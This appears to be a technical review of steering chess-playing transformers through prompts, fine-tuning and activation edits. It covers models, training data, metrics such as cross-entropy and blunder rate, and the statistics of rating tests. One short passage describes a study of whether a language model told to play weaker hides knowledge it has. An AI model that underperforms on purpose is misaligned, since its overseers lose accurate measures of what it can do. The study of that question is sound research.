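# Steering pretrained transformers: fine-tuning and activation steering tested on models trained on human chess games

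## What steering means, and why chess is used to study it

A pretrained model is a neural network trained to predict a large body of recorded data, such as web text or the moves of chess games. Its behaviour reflects everyone who contributed to that data. Steering is any deliberate change that moves this behaviour toward a chosen target, such as politer answers or more cautious chess. A developer can steer a model by changing its input, its weights (the numbers learned in training), or its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes each time it runs).

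Most practical interest in steering concerns large language models, where it is often hard to measure how much a behaviour has changed or what else changed with it. Both are easier to measure in chess. Several research groups have therefore trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on records of human games, and then tried to make them play at a given strength, like a particular person, or according to a written description.

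### How a transformer predicts the next move

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In a language model, a token is usually a word or part of one. In chess, it depends on how the researchers write down the game, and two text notations are common. Portable Game Notation (PGN) gives the piece and the square it moves to. In "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", White moves a pawn to e4, Black moves a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight (N) to f3. Universal Chess Interface (UCI) notation gives the start and end squares, so the same moves are written "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3". Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on PGN with each character as a token, which requires a vocabulary of only 32 tokens. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent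 Representation Edits in GPT Models*, used UCI.

Neither notation shows the board position. "Nf3" omits the square the knight came from, and "g1f3" doesn't identify the piece as a knight. To continue a game with legal moves (those the rules allow in the current position), a model has to work out the position from the move list.

The computation starts with a lookup that gives each token a vector, its embedding. Karvonen's vectors have 512 entries, and the two models have 8 and 16 layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the token's vector and leave the old content in the sum. This running total is the residual stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised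 Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions, with $x^l$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$:

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h \text{Att}^h_l(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. In models that output whole moves, this last map is called the policy head, and the resulting distribution over moves is called the policy. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can steer the model by adding their own vector, which the later layers process like any other contribution.

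Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to what actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(m_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $m_i$ is the move (or character) that followed the sequence $s_i$. A probability of 0.5 on the move played gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The formula does not reward winning. If most players in the data lose a bishop in some position, predicting that mistake lowers the model's loss. Next-token training therefore teaches the model to imitate whoever produced the data, including their mistakes. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) argue that training on thousands of players at once also blurs their individual styles into an average, which is one reason to steer a model after training.

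### How chess measures players and moves

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other on average. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ per game. This is 0.64 for a 100-point lead and 0.76 for a 200-point lead.

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating from results. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, had a transformer with 210 million parameters (individual weights) play 999 games against the engine Stockfish, limited to a rating of 2000. The transformer won 139, drew 283 and lost 577, a score of 0.281. That gives a rating of $2000 + 400\log_{10}(0.281/0.719)$, or about 1837.

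A chess rating depends on the scale used to calculate it, so an engine-based rating of 1837 and a Lichess rating of 1837 need not mean the same strength. Lichess, the free website that supplies most of the training games, rates its players with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the mean Lichess rating as 1525, with a tenth of players above 2000.

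Stockfish is also the usual judge of single moves. It is an open-source program, far stronger than any human, that searches through possible continuations and reports who stands better in centipawns, where 100 centipawns equal the value of one pawn. Centipawns translate poorly into practical chances, so researchers often convert them. Lichess uses

$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208 \times \text{centipawns}}}$$

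By this formula, a player who goes from an equal position to 300 centipawns behind sees their chance of winning drop from 50% to about 25%. A player who goes from 1,300 ahead to 1,000 ahead also loses 300 centipawns, but their chance of winning drops by less than two percentage points. For this reason, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg define a blunder (a serious mistake) as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. From an equal position, that is a loss of roughly 110 centipawns on the Lichess curve.

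### Three places to intervene

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare a model's possible behaviours to a landscape and each run to a path across it. A new prompt changes where the path starts, fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, and editing the activations diverts the path partway. They use "steering" only for edits to activations. In the broader sense, all three methods are steering, and editing activations is called "activation steering".

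One way to steer a model is to change its input. Badanin trained a version of CHSM8 to take a written style description alongside the moves. Under the prompt "attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative", the share of games in which the queens were exchanged within each side's first 20 moves fell from 23% to 8%, with no change to the weights. That fits an attacking style, since an attacking player wants the queen on the board. But the evidence for real aggression is mixed, because the model gave check hardly more often than before. Its rating also fell from 1797 to 1647, a gap at which it would be expected to score about 30% against the unprompted model. Badanin warns that this drop doesn't show whether the model was attacking as asked or just playing badly. Conditioning of this kind works only if earlier training has taught the network to use the extra input. *UniMaia*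 (2026) describes a way to provide that training with less compute, by attaching a text encoder to a chess policy whose own weights stay frozen.

A developer can instead change the model's weights by continuing the training on the games of an attacking player. Frisoni and colleagues made ten copies of a 50-million-parameter chess transformer and fine-tuned each on the games of one grandmaster. They computed the loss only on that player's own moves, so that the model would not learn the opponents' habits. Their examples of an attacker and a defender are Mikhail Tal and Tigran Petrosian, although the ten players in their experiment are all more recent. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) provides finer control by giving each player a short "style vector", which sets the mixture of shared weight changes that imitates that player. Adding a computed difference to this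 vector shifts the imitated style toward a human-readable attribute, such as king danger, while limiting the change in other attributes.

**Activations.** The clearest example comes from Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose transformer learned from games against itself, so it is not a model of human play. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many puzzles in which the winning move, usually part of a sacrifice, led at an intermediate layer and then lost out to a quieter move in the final output. They estimated the direction in activation space that makes the network favour moves that reduce the opponent's threats. Then they pushed the residual stream the opposite way at layer 13, near the end of the network:

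$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the direction and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. On a separate set of puzzles where the network had found the solution and dropped it, the edit recovered 71.7%. Random directions did much less. But puzzles reward forcing moves by design, and an edit that helps on them could easily hurt in ordinary games.

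The three routes also differ in how long the change lasts. New weights affect every later game until someone restores the old ones, while a prompt or an activation edit works only until the user removes it. Ostermann and colleagues regard activation edits as the more local tool, but caution that directions for different concepts overlap inside a network, so pushing along one can disturb another. They base their comparison on published results for language models and call it indicative.

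### What chess offers, and what it leaves out

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to study how closely an AI can match human decisions, and they looked for a task that meets two conditions. Machines should already be better than people at it, so that a machine's weakness does not limit the match. There should also be a large record of decisions made by people of widely different skill, with the context of each decision. Chess easily meets both conditions. The Lichess archive that Badanin downloaded runs from January 2013 to June 2026 and holds 7.95 billion games, with the players' ratings attached.

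The known board matters even more for work inside the network. Davis and colleagues point out that it lets a researcher check whether an edit is correct, while in language a researcher can often say only that the result looks plausible. If an edit is meant to remove a pawn from the model's internal board, the rules of chess determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. No comparable rules exist for checking an edit meant to make a language model more honest.

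A language model told to act like someone who is bad at trigonometry may give a wrong answer because the instruction has made its knowledge unavailable, or because it has the knowledge and does not use it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, argue that these cases are hard to tell apart in natural language, where neither proficiency nor the relevant knowledge can be measured cleanly. In chess, they could keep the position and the model's weights fixed, change only the rating given to the model, and grade its move with an engine. A program labelled each position directly from the board for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece.

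This advantage is smaller for style, because no engine scores aggression. Researchers instead count indirect signs of it, such as queen trades and checks, and these can give conflicting results, as they did under Badanin's attacking prompt.

The models are also small. Most transformers trained on human chess have between about 25 million and 210 million parameters, though a few have billions. DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, has 671 billion, more than 3,000 times as many as CHSM8. A typical chess model is trained on one kind of data and is not trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a large language model. If a method fails on a chess model, where the measurements are good, that is some reason to doubt it elsewhere, but a method that works still has to be tested on larger models.

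### Where the approach came from

The aim of predicting human moves goes back to Maia, a model that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg introduced in 2020. Maia predicts the move a person at a given level will play, whereas chess engines usually look for the best move. It matched the human move in up to 53% of positions, compared with 41% for the best version of Stockfish tested. The idea of editing a model's internal board comes from research on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves and found that it held a representation of the board that they could change.

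Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was then illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares.

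A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc as flipped. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average difference from 2.68 moves to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

These probes were nonlinear, and linear ones had failed. Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes failed because they labeled discs as black or white, while the network records whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine" and "yours", a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. They could then edit the network's representation of the board by adding one vector at each layer, with an average error of 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*,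 later trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

The Othello edits worked on a model trained on random games, but Karvonen notes that the same techniques gave poor results on a model trained on human games. This left open whether models form an editable representation of the board only when trained on large synthetic datasets. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset, with 132,921 games, was too small. Chess allowed a test with about 120 times as many human games. The transformers trained on 16 million human games from Lichess formed a board representation that linear probes could read and vector additions could edit.

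## Choosing a chess model to steer

Karvonen's transformers had to infer the board from the text of the game, while other chess models receive it as input. A researcher who wants to study or edit a model's internal board needs a model of the first kind. For research on playing strength, a model that takes the position and the player's rating as separate inputs is more useful, because the researcher can change the rating without changing the position.

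### Models that read the moves

Karvonen's two Chess-GPT models have 25 million and 50 million parameters, and their moves are legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. The smaller one took 72 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. The models read a game one character at a time, and their limit of 1,023 characters holds only about 92 moves by each side. After that, the model has to continue without the start of the game.

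The 12-layer model of Davis and colleagues uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It has 72 tokens: the 64 squares, the four pieces a pawn can promote to when it reaches the last rank, and four special markers. A normal move takes two tokens, so the model predicts the starting square and then the destination. It was trained on 94 million games from June 2023, including one-minute games and games played by bots. Its moves are legal 99.9% of the time, and most of the errors come right after promotions, which are rare in the data. Davis and colleagues found that different move orders leading to the same position produce similar activations, so an edit designed for a position should work whichever order the moves came in.

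*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a 355-million-parameter model trained on 91 million blitz games (three to five minutes per player) played in 2022. Each whole move is one token, out of 1,968 possible moves, and the players' ratings come before the first move. Besides the next move, Allie predicts how long a person would think and who will win, and it can resign.

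Allie's top move was legal in 100.0% of positions from human games, after rounding. In games of random moves, the figure was 99.9% overall and 96.6% when the king was in check (under attack, so the player must respond). A near-perfect score on ordinary games can therefore overstate how well a model tracks the board. This matters because steering can easily push a model into positions that people rarely reach.

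Allie started from the weights of a GPT-2 language model. Badanin tried something similar for CHSM8, the model that follows written style descriptions, but decided against it. After 55 minutes of training, a language model with 494 million parameters had a validation loss of 4.13, compared with 3.67 for a chess-only model with 26 million parameters, which had processed about 15 times as many positions in that time. The test shows that starting from a language model was a poor use of a fixed amount of training time, but it doesn't show which model would be better after long training.

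### Models that read the board

The original Maia consisted of nine convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the board to detect local patterns. There was one network for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. Because they were trained separately, their predictions could change erratically from one level to the next. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) measured how often the probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating. It did so in about 1% of positions for the original Maia and 27% for Maia-2, a single network that covers all levels.

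Maia-2 has 23.3 million parameters and is only partly a transformer. Its input is 18 grids, each 8×8, that mark the pieces, the side to move and the special moves still available. Twelve convolutional blocks turn these grids into eight feature maps, and each map becomes one token for two transformer blocks. Only the transformer blocks use the rating, so the convolutional blocks produce the same output for a beginner and an expert.

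That is convenient for research on skill. According to Jiao and colleagues, the final policy head receives no separate rating input either, so any effect of the rating has to arise in the two transformer blocks. The design is less convenient for activation steering because there are only two layers at which to compare edits, and each token represents a learned pattern across the whole board, whereas a researcher would usually want tokens that represent squares or moves.

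Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is a full transformer with eight layers. Its input is 64 tokens, one per square. Each token records what stood on that square in the current position and the previous seven, along with both players' ratings. Attention in an ordinary transformer has no built-in information about how chess pieces move. Maia-3 adds an extra term, computed from the position, to the attention scores. In one example, this term directs attention from a rook's square to the squares a rook's move away. The output is a score for every pair of start and end squares. Researchers can trace both the activations and the move scores to particular squares.

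Monroe and colleagues trained versions of Maia-3 with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. The largest matched the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search and 52.0% for Maia-2. Even the smallest reached 55.4%. Because Maia-3 takes a rating as input, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) could keep the model's weights fixed and track how computation shifts between layers as the rating rises.

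Without the earlier positions, the accuracy of the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3 drops from 55.4% to 54.0%. *Otter* (2026) reports a gain of 5.24 percentage points for a small model that combines the board with the last 20 moves and the clock, compared with a version that receives only the position. Monroe and colleagues think that history helps because it gives information about the player. If so, it could interfere with a steering experiment, since a history full of beginner's mistakes may work against a rating input of 2000. Maia-2 receives no history, so it predicts human moves less well but allows a cleaner test of the rating input's effect.

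### Human moves or engine evaluations

The training target matters as much as the input. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, used positions from 10 million human games but ignored the players' moves. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. The resulting transformers take a position, written as a string of 77 characters, and one candidate move as input, and predict Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, a program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction. These models are often called "searchless" because they do not explore possible continuations.

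If 60% of players at some level take a pawn and lose a knight as a result, a model trained on their games should give that capture a probability of about 0.6. A model trained on Stockfish's estimates should give the capture a low chance of winning, but its training doesn't distinguish this common mistake from an equally bad move that nobody plays. Adding noise or restricting the network could make this second model weaker, but wouldn't teach it which mistakes people make. The model is therefore a poor choice for steering toward a human level or style, though it is well suited to studying how a network evaluates positions.

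Badanin tested many of these models the same way as CHSM8, in about 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. Each model always played its highest-scoring legal move. Models with a rating input received 2800, or their highest setting.

| Model | Parameters | Rating against Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 (blitz version) | 23 million | 1657 |
| CHSM8 | 210 million | 1837 |
| Chess-GPT | 50 million | 1873 |
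| Otter | 15 million | 2021 |
| Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie | 5.6 billion | 2232 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 2271 |
| Searchless, small | 9 million | 2403 |
| Searchless, large | 270 million | 2505 |
| Searchless, medium | 136 million | 2584 |

The engine-trained models are the strongest, and even the smallest of them is stronger than Maia-3. Smaller differences are less reliable, because results against one engine don't always predict results against other models. Chess-GPT rates 36 points above CHSM8 here, but CHSM8 scored 75.1% when the two played each other. The medium searchless model rates above the large one here, but the order was reversed in a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues. In Karvonen's own test, the larger Chess-GPT scored 64% against a Stockfish setting of about 1300, which implies a rating near 1400, much lower than its rating here.

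### Preparing the games

A model can only imitate the kinds of play in its training data, so the choice of games limits what steering can achieve later. Badanin describes this step in unusual detail. CHSM8's data began as 7.95 billion Lichess games, and 1.07 billion remained after filtering. A game had to meet these conditions:

- It was a rated game of standard chess between two humans, both rated at least 1800.
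- Its estimated length was at least 180 seconds per player. The estimate is the starting time plus 40 times the seconds added after each move.
- It ended in a normal win, loss or draw. Badanin removed abandoned games and games lost on time, which are about a quarter of all blitz games.
- A chess program could replay every move legally.

Badanin also cut each game at the first position where the player to move had less than 15 seconds left, to exclude rushed moves. This kept 94% of the moves in blitz games. Games from before April 2017 have no clock data, so they stayed whole.

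The length condition uses arithmetic instead of Lichess's labels because the meaning of the labels changed. Until April 2017 the site had no "rapid" category, and "classical" covered all games of about 8 minutes or more. Since then, "classical" has covered only games of 25 minutes or more. The same label-based filter kept 28.8% of the games from January 2013 but only 0.6% of those from June 2026. Training a model on that selection would have given far too much weight to the early years without producing an error message.

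Because of its rating filter, CHSM8 would be a strange starting point for steering a model to imitate a beginner. The average Lichess player is rated well below 1800, so CHSM8's training data contains almost no examples of how ordinary players go wrong. Allie and Maia-3 were trained on games resampled to give different rating levels roughly equal weight. For Maia-2, Tang and colleagues also oversampled games between players of unequral strength, which are rare. They used only rapid games, 169 million in total, because Lichess rates each speed separately and an 1800 rapid player is weaker than an 1800 blitz player. CHSM8's single threshold of 1800 therefore admits weaker players in rapid than in blitz.

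### Splitting moves into parts, and masking illegal ones

CHSM8 describes each move by four fields: start square, end square, piece type and promotion piece. A separate token for every combination would require 64 × 64 × 6 × 5 = 122,880 entries. At CHSM8's width, the input and output tables for those tokens would need 236 million parameters, more than the rest of the network. Four small tables for the separate fields need about 0.27 million. The network has one output for each field, and the score of a move is the sum

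$$\log p(\text{start}) + \log p(\text{end}) + \log p(\text{piece}) + \log p(\text{promotion})$$

The drawback of this saving is that the model predicts the four outputs independently. For example, suppose White has rooks on a1 and f1 with empty squares between them, and half of all players move the a1 rook to c1 while the other half move the f1 rook to e1. The start output gives a1 and f1 a probability of one half each, and the end output does the same for c1 and e1. The model then assigns a quarter to each of the four combinations, including a1 to e1 and f1 to c1, which nobody plays. The model of Davis and colleagues avoids this problem by predicting the end square after the start square is known, but it needs a second step for each move.

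During play, a chess library lists the legal moves and CHSM8 scores only those. This is called masking. If $p(m)$ is the probability the model gives to move $m$, the masked policy is

$$\tilde p(m) = \frac{p(m)}{\sum_{m' \in \text{legal}} p(m')}$$

Dividing by the total probability on legal moves hides how much the model had put on illegal ones. Suppose an activation edit reduces the legal total from 0.99 to 0.30. The masked policy still adds up to 1 and every move is still legal, so a damaged model may look like one that has only changed its style. Badanin did not measure legality for CHSM8, since masking guarantees it. Karvonen accepted an edit to playing strength only if more than 98% of the moves remained legal. Davis and colleagues record the total probability on legal moves, which averages 0.997 before any edit.

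Masking is even more misleading when the edit changes the model's internal representation of the board. If a researcher deletes a pawn from that representation, a rook behind the pawn may gain new moves. Those moves are the best evidence that the edit worked, but a mask based on the real board removes them.

Badanin also tried removing clearly impossible options during training, such as starting from an empty square. This nearly doubled the loss measured without a mask, from 3.34 to 6.43, because the model never had to learn to avoid them. A mild penalty for putting probability on such options, which CHSM8 uses, lowered the loss by only 0.004 in a single run. An experimenter can still use masking to play full games, but should also save the unmasked probabilities.

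### Matching the model to the question

| Research question | Suitable model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can an edit change the model's internal board? | Chess-GPT, or the GPT-2 model of Davis and colleagues | The model must track the board itself, and illegal moves expose failed edits |
| How does a player's rating change the choice of move in a fixed position? | Maia-2 | The rating enters in only two blocks, and there is no move history |
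| Which squares and layers matter for a human-like move? | Maia-3 | One token per square, eight transformer layers and the best move matching |
| How do earlier moves and time affect human play? | Allie or Otter | Allie predicts thinking time, and Otter takes the clock as input |
| Can written instructions or a player's games change style? | CHSM8 | Public weights and data for both, but only from players rated 1800 or higher |
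| How does a network judge positions without search? | A searchless model | It learned Stockfish's evaluations and plays the strongest chess of the group |

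## Defining the wanted behaviour and measuring it

Requests such as "play aggressively" and "play like a 1200" are too vague to test. A researcher has to choose numerical measures for them before steering the model, because someone who chooses the measures afterwards can usually find one that moved in the wanted direction.

"Play like a 1200" is the easier request. Once the researcher chooses a rating scale, such as Lichess blitz, the games of 1200-rated players show what the model should do. A low rating alone doesn't show success, because a strong engine weakened with random moves can also get a low rating. The steered model should match people at that level on several measures, including how often they blunder.

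"Play aggressively" is harder, because a researcher has only indirect signs of it to count.

### Agreement with human moves

Move matching is the share of positions where the model's top move is the one the human played. In Badanin's test on games by 99 top players, a random legal move would match 5.8% of the time, and a version of CHSM8 with no prompt matched 54.7%. Most of that agreement comes from moves any strong player would choose, so even a good imitation of one person may raise the figure by only a point or two.

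Move matching ignores everything below the model's top choice. *UniMaia* therefore also reports expected accuracy, the average probability that the model gives to the human's move. Cross-entropy uses the same probability but takes its logarithm, which makes a large difference. Suppose that 60% of 1200-rated players castle in some position and the other 40% push a pawn. Two models would score as follows:

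| Model's probabilities | Move matching | Expected accuracy | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle 60%, push 40% | 60% | 52.0% | 0.67 |
| Castle 99%, push 1% | 60% | 59.8% | 1.85 |

The 60/40 model reproduces these players exactly, but only cross-entropy ranks it first, while expected accuracy ranks the overconfident model higher. An intervention that merely raises the probability a model gives its top move can therefore look like an improvement unless the researcher also reports cross-entropy.

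Results also depend on which moves are counted. On two of its tests, *UniMaia* also reports results without the first 10 plies (a ply is one move by one side), to focus on general play. It keeps them in tests where the prompt may name an opening. When a language model produces an illegal move, the evaluation replaces it with a random legal one. This keeps the comparison simple, but the model's failure to follow the rules then shows up only as slightly lower accuracy.

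### Does the instruction make a difference?

For a model that takes written descriptions, Badanin calculates the cross-entropy of the same human moves with the right description, with a description of another game, and with none. One version of CHSM8 scored 2.81 with the right description, 3.12 with a wrong one and 2.95 with none. The gap of 0.30 between the right and wrong descriptions means that the human's moves were, on geometric average, about 35% more probable under the right one.

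Compared with the loss without a description, the right description lowered the loss by 0.14 and the wrong one raised it by 0.17. A model can widen the gap between these two losses without getting better at imitation, by predicting badly whenever the description is wrong. Badanin saw this in some early training runs, where the loss under the right description rose too. The loss values are specific to CHSM8 because they add up the losses of its four output fields, so a lower value from a model with a different output format would not show that it predicts people better.

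### Mistakes and counted behaviours

To measure the quality of a move, a researcher compares it with the best move available. Centipawn loss is the difference in Stockfish's evaluation. Win-probability loss is the same difference after conversion to a chance of winning:

$$\Delta W = W(\text{best move}) - W(\text{move played})$$

The blunder rate is the share of moves for which $\Delta W$ is at least 0.10. Players with the same average loss can have different blunder rates. For example, a player who loses 3 percentage points on each of ten moves and one who plays nine perfect moves and then loses 30 points both lose an average of 3 points per move, but their blunder rates are 0% and 10%.

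Jiao and colleagues add an "ignore rate", the share of moves that fail to deal with a particular feature of the position. When a piece is threatened, a program checks whether the move relocates or defends it. The ignore rate can show whether better play comes from the skill the researcher meant to change.

The choice of positions affects all of these figures. In one test by Jiao and colleagues, Maia-2 blundered 52.5% of the time before any intervention. They had selected positions in which its move at the lowest rating was a blunder, so this figure doesn't show how often it blunders in ordinary games.

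For style, Badanin counts events in complete games:

- the share of games in which the queens are off the board by ply 40, which is move 20 for each side
- pawn moves as a share of the model's own moves
- the share of castling that goes to the queenside (the side of the board where the queen starts)
- checks per move

Another of Badanin's programs counts captures, sacrifices and pieces attacking the squares around the enemy king. These would all be reasonable signs of aggression.

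Each percentage needs a stated denominator. One version of CHSM8, when prompted to castle queenside, did so in 97% of the games in which it castled but in 89% of all games. A comparison that mixed these two measures would show an effect of 8 percentage points where none exists.

### Measuring strength, and how many games it takes

Badanin's rating test uses Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000. With $W$ wins and $D$ draws in $N$ games, the score and the rating are

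$$S = \frac{W + D/2}{N}, \qquad \text{Elo} = 2000 + 400\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

This is how the 28.1% score of CHSM8's base model became a rating of about 1837.

The formula gives the most precise ratings when the opponents are close in strength. Raising a score from 28% to 29% adds about 9 rating points, while raising it from 2% to 3% adds 72. In Badanin's tests, a language model called C1 drew 12 of 1,000 games against the same opponent and won none, which gave it a rating of 1112 with a 95% interval from 968 to 1190. A weaker opponent would give a more precise rating for a model this weak.

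As a general guide, Badanin gives 95% intervals of about 70 points either way for 100 games, 50 for 200, 30 for 1,000 and 21 for 2,000. The figures for large samples are cautious, since the interval calculated from CHSM8's 999 games runs from 1817 to 1856, or about 20 points either way. Halving the uncertainty takes roughly four times as many games.

A difference between two measured ratings is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either rating. In a test of 100 games per prompt, one version of CHSM8 appeared to lose 66 points when prompted to attack. With 1,000 games, the loss was 165. The smaller test was uncertain by about 100 points either way, so its result was compatible with anything from a loss of 165 points to a small gain.

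Detecting a large change in style takes fewer games. If a prompt raises early queen trades from 20% to 60% of games, 100 games per condition are plenty, because each share is uncertain by at most 10 percentage points.

### The luck of the best run

Noise is a bigger problem when a researcher tries many versions and keeps the best, an effect economists call the winner's curse. Suppose 70 versions are equally strong, and each rating has a typical error (standard deviation) of 15 points, Badanin's estimate for a 1,000-game test. The highest-rated version will then appear about 35 points stronger than it is, on average.

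Badanin chose CHSM8's main style model from about 70 short training runs, many of them tested at first on far fewer than 1,000 games. The chosen model rated 1817 on one set of 1,000 games and 1776 on another. Its selection score, the sum of five standardised measures of style and strength, fell from 4.8 to 0.8. Badanin accepts that part of the model's lead was probably luck, or the result of tuning to the five prompts used in the evaluation.

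The 20 most promising runs were each tested on 1,000 games per prompt. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is less than the measurement error, so they give no evidence that any of these training recipes produced a stronger player than the others. The rate of early queen trades had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points and a measurement error of 1.5, so some of those differences were probably real.

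The remedy is to test the best-scoring model again on new games and report that result. Retraining it from a different random starting point also helps, because more test games can't show whether one training run was lucky.

Another weakness of the selection score is that it counts a larger loss of strength under the attack prompt as a good sign, although the model may just be playing badly.

### Why one opponent is not enough

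Karvonen's Chess-GPT rates slightly higher against Stockfish than CHSM8's base model, but CHSM8 scored 75.1% when the two models played each other, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points. More games against Stockfish would not resolve this contradiction, because the limited Stockfish mixes deliberate mistakes into strong play, and success against it doesn't necessarily carry over to other opponents.

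Badanin therefore also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each player one strength, chosen to make the full set of results most probable. The difference between two strengths predicts the expected score just as an Elo difference does. Fitted to 64,746 games among 20 players, with Stockfish fixed at 2000, the model rates CHSM8 at 1953 and Chess-GPT at 1786, which agrees with the result of their match. The comparison still isn't neutral, because the other public models never played each other and can be compared only through their games against Stockfish and Badanin's own models.

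Style counts also depend on the opponent, because a queen trade requires moves from both players. Badanin ran a second style test against another CHSM8 model, played each opening twice with the colours swapped, and counted only the prompted side's moves after the opening. The prompt to attack the king clearly increased the number of checks in these games, but had barely increased it against Stockfish.

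### Describing an individual player

Stylometry means identifying people from their actions alone. In chess, it means identifying who played a set of games, and success shows that the games contain something distinctive to that player. One method keeps a separate model of each candidate and picks the candidate whose model matches the most moves. This takes too much computation when there are thousands of candidates.

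*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* instead fits a new style vector $u$ to the unidentified games and compares it with the stored vector $v$ of each known player, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Choosing the candidate with the closest vector gave the right player 94.4% of the time, with 100 games per player and 47,864 candidates. To check the vectors themselves, the researchers divided the games of each of 50 players into 50 parts and fitted a vector to each part. Vectors from the same player were far more alike than vectors from different players.

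A researcher could use the same procedure to judge an imitation, by having the steered model play 100 games and checking whether the procedure identifies the intended player. A correct identification might still depend on something narrow, such as a favourite opening, so the test is worth repeating without the opening moves.

Stylometry can identify whose games these resemble, but it doesn't describe the style. To describe it, *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* uses hand-written scoring functions from Stockfish, each of which measures one aspect of a position, such as the danger to a king or the use of a pair of bishops. A model of the player chooses a move in each of a fixed set of positions, and the average change in each score forms a style profile. In one comparison, the models of five players each chose moves in 131,072 positions.

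Because everyone faces the same positions, differences between profiles can't come from different openings or opponents. But the profile describes the model of the player, including any errors it makes in imitating them. It also measures only what a single move changes, so a quiet move that prepares an attack may add nothing to the score for king danger.

### Performance in unfamiliar positions

A model can score well on all of these measures in ordinary games and still fail elsewhere. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess transformers with 86 million parameters each and had them play Black against a program that made only legal moves. A model failed if it ever produced an illegal move. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

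Small error rates add up over a game. At 99.8% per move, the chance of at least one illegal move in 60 moves is already 11%. Unfamiliar positions made matters much worse. For the standard model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess, Balogh and Jelasity found these failure rates against an opponent that moved at random:

| Opening moves before the test | Games with an illegal move |
|---|---|
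| Taken from the training games | 10.7% |
| Random, 10 per side | 24.4% |
| Random, 20 per side | 36.0% |
| Random, 30 per side | 49.5% |

An opponent that chose each move to maximise the chance of an illegal reply got one in 86.4% of games that began with the longest random openings.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports more favourable results. Its 270-million-parameter model made only legal moves in ordinary test positions. The training data excluded all boards with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, such as three white queens, but the model's moves on such boards were still legal 97.2% of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, they were legal 90.2% of the time. However, this model receives the board as input and learned from Stockfish's moves, while Balogh and Jelasity's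 models must work out the board from the move list. The two studies don't show which difference matters more.

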